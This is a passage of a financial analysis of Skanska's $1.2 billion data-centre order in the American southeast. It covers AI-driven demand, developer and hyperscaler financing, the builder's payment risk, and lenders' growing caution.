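Skanska did not mention AI when it announced the order, and the evidence for a connection is indirect. Reuters included the order in an article about the AI data centre boom. In February 2026, Construction Dive wrote that AI was largely behind the high demand for Skanska's data centre projects. Chief executive Anders Danielsson told it that he did not believe there was an AI bubble that would affect data centre development. He seems to accept that AI spending matters to his market.

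These statements suggest that Skanska's clients would order fewer data centres if AI spending fell sharply. They do not show what will run in these four buildings. A client could have ordered them because of AI even if it runs only ordinary business software there, for example if AI had filled its older data centres.

The size of the buildings is weak evidence of how they will be used. Training the largest AI models takes many chips working closely together, which favours large buildings. Skanska's four would average 25 to 50 MW on the earlier estimates. By comparison, TeraWulf, an American developer, has announced a 401 MW campus for the AI company Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, whose three buildings will average 134 MW. Smaller buildings can still run finished models for users, and several on one site can work together.

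### Two ways to pay for a data centre

A hyperscaler that builds for itself pays the builder from company funds, including cash from its business and money it borrows in its own name. Its lenders judge the whole company, so it can start a building without showing them that the building will be profitable.

A developer rarely has enough money to pay for construction alone. It first looks for a tenant to sign a prelease, a lease on an unfinished building. It then puts in some of its own money, called equity, and borrows the rest with the lease and the building as security. The tenant pays no rent during construction, so the financing also has to cover the interest until the building opens. After that, the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. Many developers refinance at this point, replacing the construction loan with a cheaper long-term one.

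Cipher Digital, a former cryptocurrency miner, used this method in June 2026 to raise $810 million for a data centre in West Texas that Amazon has leased for 15 years, according to *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rating agencies place junk bonds below investment grade because they see a considerable risk of default. Cipher's bonds pay 6.25 percent interest, or about $51 million a year. Amazon can easily afford its rent, but Cipher still has to finish the building.

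The Kentucky campus is a much larger example. TeraWulf plans to raise about $5 billion from junk bonds and add $1 billion of equity, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic's lease lasts 20 years and should bring in about $19 billion:

$19 billion / 20 years = $950 million a year

TeraWulf pays 7.75 percent on bonds it sold in October 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). At that rate, interest on $5 billion would be about $388 million a year. The average rent would cover that almost two and a half times, before running costs and debt repayment. But TeraWulf owes interest from the time it sells the bonds, and it receives no rent until the halls open. If the whole campus opened six months late, TeraWulf would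 owe another $194 million in interest before any rent came in.

A developer in that position has good reason to demand compensation from its builder for every day of delay. American building contracts often set the daily amount in advance. Skanska has not said whether the southeastern contract does.

### What Skanska could lose

A builder is a lender of sorts, because it does the work before the client pays for it. The southeastern order averages $50 million of work a month. Suppose the client stopped paying halfway through, with two monthly bills outstanding and 5 percent of the earlier payments held back:

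2 × $50 million + 5% × $600 million = $130 million

That is more than twice the $48 million to $60 million in operating profit the whole order might earn. Skanska would also lose the unfinished half of the work from its backlog. An advance payment from the client would reduce the loss. Some contracts also let a builder delay paying subcontractors until the client pays, which shifts part of the loss to smaller firms.

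A hyperscaler client that leaves a bill unpaid is more likely to be disputing it than short of money. It might cancel the buildings if its plans changed, but it could afford to pay for the work already done. The main risk is that a project company with few assets signed the contract, in which case Skanska would need a guarantee from the parent company to be sure of collecting.

A developer may depend on its lenders for every payment to the builder. Lenders usually release the loan in stages as work progresses, and can stop if costs exceed the budget or the tenant gets into trouble. The builder may then have an unpaid bill and a client that owns little except an unfinished building. American states let builders register a claim against the property, called a mechanic's lien, but in many states the lender's mortgage takes priority if it was registered before work began. A careful builder therefore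 asks for proof of financing before starting.

Handover reduces the builder's risk much more than the lender's. Skanska needs its client to be able to pay until late 2028, and then until the money held back has been collected. A lender that finances a 15-year lease needs the tenant to stay solvent for most of those years. If the tenant failed in 2031, the developer and its lenders would bear the loss, while Skanska would probably lose only future orders.

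### How large the order is

The order is small compared with what the largest hyperscalers spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 spending plans that four companies gave with their third-quarter results. The cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending, which includes buildings and computers.

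| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | $1.2 billion as a share | Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.5% | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 0.6% | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.7% | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.8–0.9% | −$2.1 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | 0.16–0.17% | −$26.1 billion |

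Together the four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day, so they would spend the value of Skanska's order in about 14 hours. Much of their money goes on computers, so construction spending is a fairer comparison. ConstructConnect counted $81.5 billion of American data centre construction in the first half of 2026. Skanska will spread its work over two years, and at that national pace, the order's $600 million a year would be almost 0.4 percent of the total.

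Three of the four companies spent more cash than they brought in during the quarter, so even a hyperscaler's "own funds" now include savings and borrowed money. AI investment was one cause, but Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the chips it sells, as 王 notes.

The American builder Fluor has won a comparable job to build all three data centres on TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, with delivery between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. The articles on the deal do not give the contract's value, but TeraWulf has estimated the development costs at $4 billion to $4.5 billion (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*), or $10 million to $11.2 million per MW, which is close to the cost guides' averages. If Skanska's contract covered the same costs, $1.2 billion would pay for 107 to 120 MW.

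Fluor's project is therefore two to four times as large as Skanska's in electric capacity, and its client, TeraWulf, is far weaker financially than a hyperscaler. TeraWulf's market value in early November was about $5.8 billion, slightly less than the $6 billion of debt and equity it plans to put into this campus. It announced Fluor's contract about a month before news of the bond sale, when it had yet to receive most of the money for the buildings. It had raised about $1 billion from new shares in April, partly for Kentucky, so Fluor may have had enough security to begin.

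### Signs that demand will last

By mid-2026, tenants had already leased more than 80 percent of the record 7.5 GW under construction in eight major American markets, according to CBRE's figures in Gosciak and Calero. That leaves less than 1.5 GW without a tenant, so developers are building mainly for customers who have already signed leases. The figure is weaker evidence about companies that build for their own use, because CBRE mostly leaves out their data centres. If Skanska's client is one of these companies, its four buildings may not be counted.

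The hyperscalers' customers are also buying more computing. 王 reports that third-quarter revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 103 percent at Google's, though Google's figure includes sales of its own AI chips. Microsoft has $677 billion in signed business contracts that it has yet to fulfil, 73 percent more than a year earlier. It cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, so the cut doesn't suggest a shortage of customers.

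Danielsson's account agrees with these figures. He told Reuters in November, "We don't see any slowdown," and said established customers were ordering larger facilities instead of postponing projects. The southeastern order only partly matches his description, because the client ordered more buildings at once rather than larger ones.

Skanska's bookings are better evidence of demand than its chief executive's opinion, since he has an interest in sounding confident. Skanska won SEK 9.5 billion of data centre work worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025, Construction Dive reported. The southeastern order alone was worth SEK 11.2 billion. With that order, at least one client committed to construction until 2028, although it could have ordered one building and waited.

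### What a prelease proves

A tenant that signs a prelease is legally bound to pay rent for many years. Ares, an investment company that owns data centres, leases them to hyperscalers for 12 to 15 years with no right to terminate, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Blackstone, another investor, says that 96 percent of its counterparties have investment-grade ratings, so they can probably honour their commitments.

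The same clause is worth less if the tenant runs out of money. American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company give up its leases and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. On a lease like the one in Kentucky, the claim would be about $2.9 billion of the promised $19 billion, and the landlord would have to share the tenant's remaining assets with other creditors. CBRE's 80 percent counts leased megawatts regardless of the tenants' financial strength.

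Google has addressed this problem in the Kentucky project by agreeing to back Anthropic's lease obligations. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the backing will last until Anthropic has an investment-grade rating. According to Moadel, the support for each lease begins only when the last data hall under that lease goes into service, so it does not protect TeraWulf's lenders if construction fails, and Fluor cannot rely on it for payment.

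TeraWulf had used Google's support before, when it sold $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders. Moody's and Fitch still rated the bonds just below investment grade. Investors were eager to lend, but they wanted a richer company behind the tenant. That is a reason to be cautious about AI companies as tenants, though Google's willingness to provide the support is also a sign of confidence, since it would have to pay if the tenant defaulted.

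A tenant also has to earn far more than the rent for its data centre to be worthwhile. Anthropic's lease works out at about $2.4 million per MW a year. If the computers cost $25 million per MW, JLL's upper figure for AI, and last five years, they add another $5 million a year:

$2.4 million + $5 million = $7.4 million per MW a year

A tenant with 100 MW would then need $740 million a year before paying for electricity or staff. A hyperscaler can cover a shortfall from its other businesses and keep paying rent on a building that loses money, so the lender is safe. But the hyperscaler would have little reason to order another building. A builder's next contract therefore depends more on whether the existing buildings make money than on whether the tenants pay their rent.

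### Caution among lenders

Moody's warned in October 2026 that weaker borrowers could struggle to refinance loans maturing between 2027 and 2029. According to EconoTimes, the warning covered loans across many sectors, not data centre loans in particular. 财新网's *穆迪：私募信贷对接AI融资，哪些风险点值得关注* (2026) adds that the concern is private loans made from 2020 to 2022, when interest rates were much lower. Most of the current data centre boom came later.

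Moody's other concerns do apply to data centres. It pointed out that a finished building may still lack power or paying users, and that delays postpone revenue and make refinancing harder. It also considered business ties among the companies involved a risk. In an earlier report on private lending, Moody's (2026) wrote that the outcome of very large deals depends more on the strength of the companies behind them. If one company rents the building, another guarantees the rent and both depend on AI revenue, the guarantee is weakest when the lender needs it.

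The maturing loans could also affect new projects indirectly. If Skanska's client is a developer with a three-year construction loan from 2026, it will need to refinance in 2029, at the same time as many older borrowers. If it owed $1 billion and the interest rate were 2 percentage points higher than planned, it would pay an extra $20 million a year, while its lease would fix the rent it receives or allow only small annual increases. By then Skanska should have finished the buildings and been paid.

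Lenders have already become more selective about data centres. Coen (2026), in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective*, links this to doubts about data centres as a type of investment and to local opposition. Morgan Stanley's strategists expect the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their plans, but think companies with lower credit ratings may have to limit their spending (EconoTimes, *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing*, 2026). The rating agency S&P does not expect lending to stop in 2027, but thinks weaker borrowers could pay more to borrow and lose access to credit sooner (EconoTimes, *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027*, 2026).

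The hyperscalers will need lenders too. Moody's expects the five largest and CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 and to rely more on debt, 宋 (2026) reports in *穆迪警告：美国六大AI企业2027年支出将突破1万亿美元，风险正流向贷款机构*. S&P expects six of the largest companies to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王. Shareholders have also become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent in a day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

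### Skanska's choice of clients

Danielsson told Reuters that Skanska's core customers are large, financially strong international technology groups and that the company is "a bit more careful" about the many new developers. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk of unpaid bills, because lenders are becoming stricter mainly with weaker borrowers. Skanska was already selective in February, when he said it looked for projects where it had a good relationship with the client and the right organisation in place.

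The client for the southeastern order is an existing one, which fits the policy, although an existing client can still be short of money. Danielsson's description also makes it somewhat more likely that the client is a large technology company paying from its own funds. But his description is weak evidence about any single contract, because at least one of Skanska's American clients builds colocation halls for tenants.

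Choosing strong clients does not protect Skanska if the industry builds too much. Those worried about overbuilding cite the negative cash flows and growing debt. They also note that new chips can make older ones uncompetitive within a few years, so the companies may have to replace their computers before earning back the cost. Others cite fast-growing cloud revenue and the shortage of space to lease. Their case looks stronger for the next year or two, because customers are already paying for computing and waiting for more. The evidence is much thinner for the years after 2028, when the buildings ordered now will need users.

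Builders would feel a slowdown before anyone else, since they work on new capacity. Suppose a market has 10,000 MW of data centres and demand grows 20 percent in a year, so it needs 2,000 MW of new buildings. If growth slows to 10 percent the next year, the market, now at 12,000 MW, needs only 1,200 MW more. Builders then have 40 percent less work, even though demand is still rising.

Such a drop would hurt Skanska but be manageable. Data centres made up an estimated 12 to 13 percent of its backlog at the end of September 2026. If new data centre orders halved and nothing replaced them, the backlog would eventually shrink by about 6 percent. Skanska could move some of its data centre specialists to other projects, while a developer with an empty building would still owe interest on its debt.
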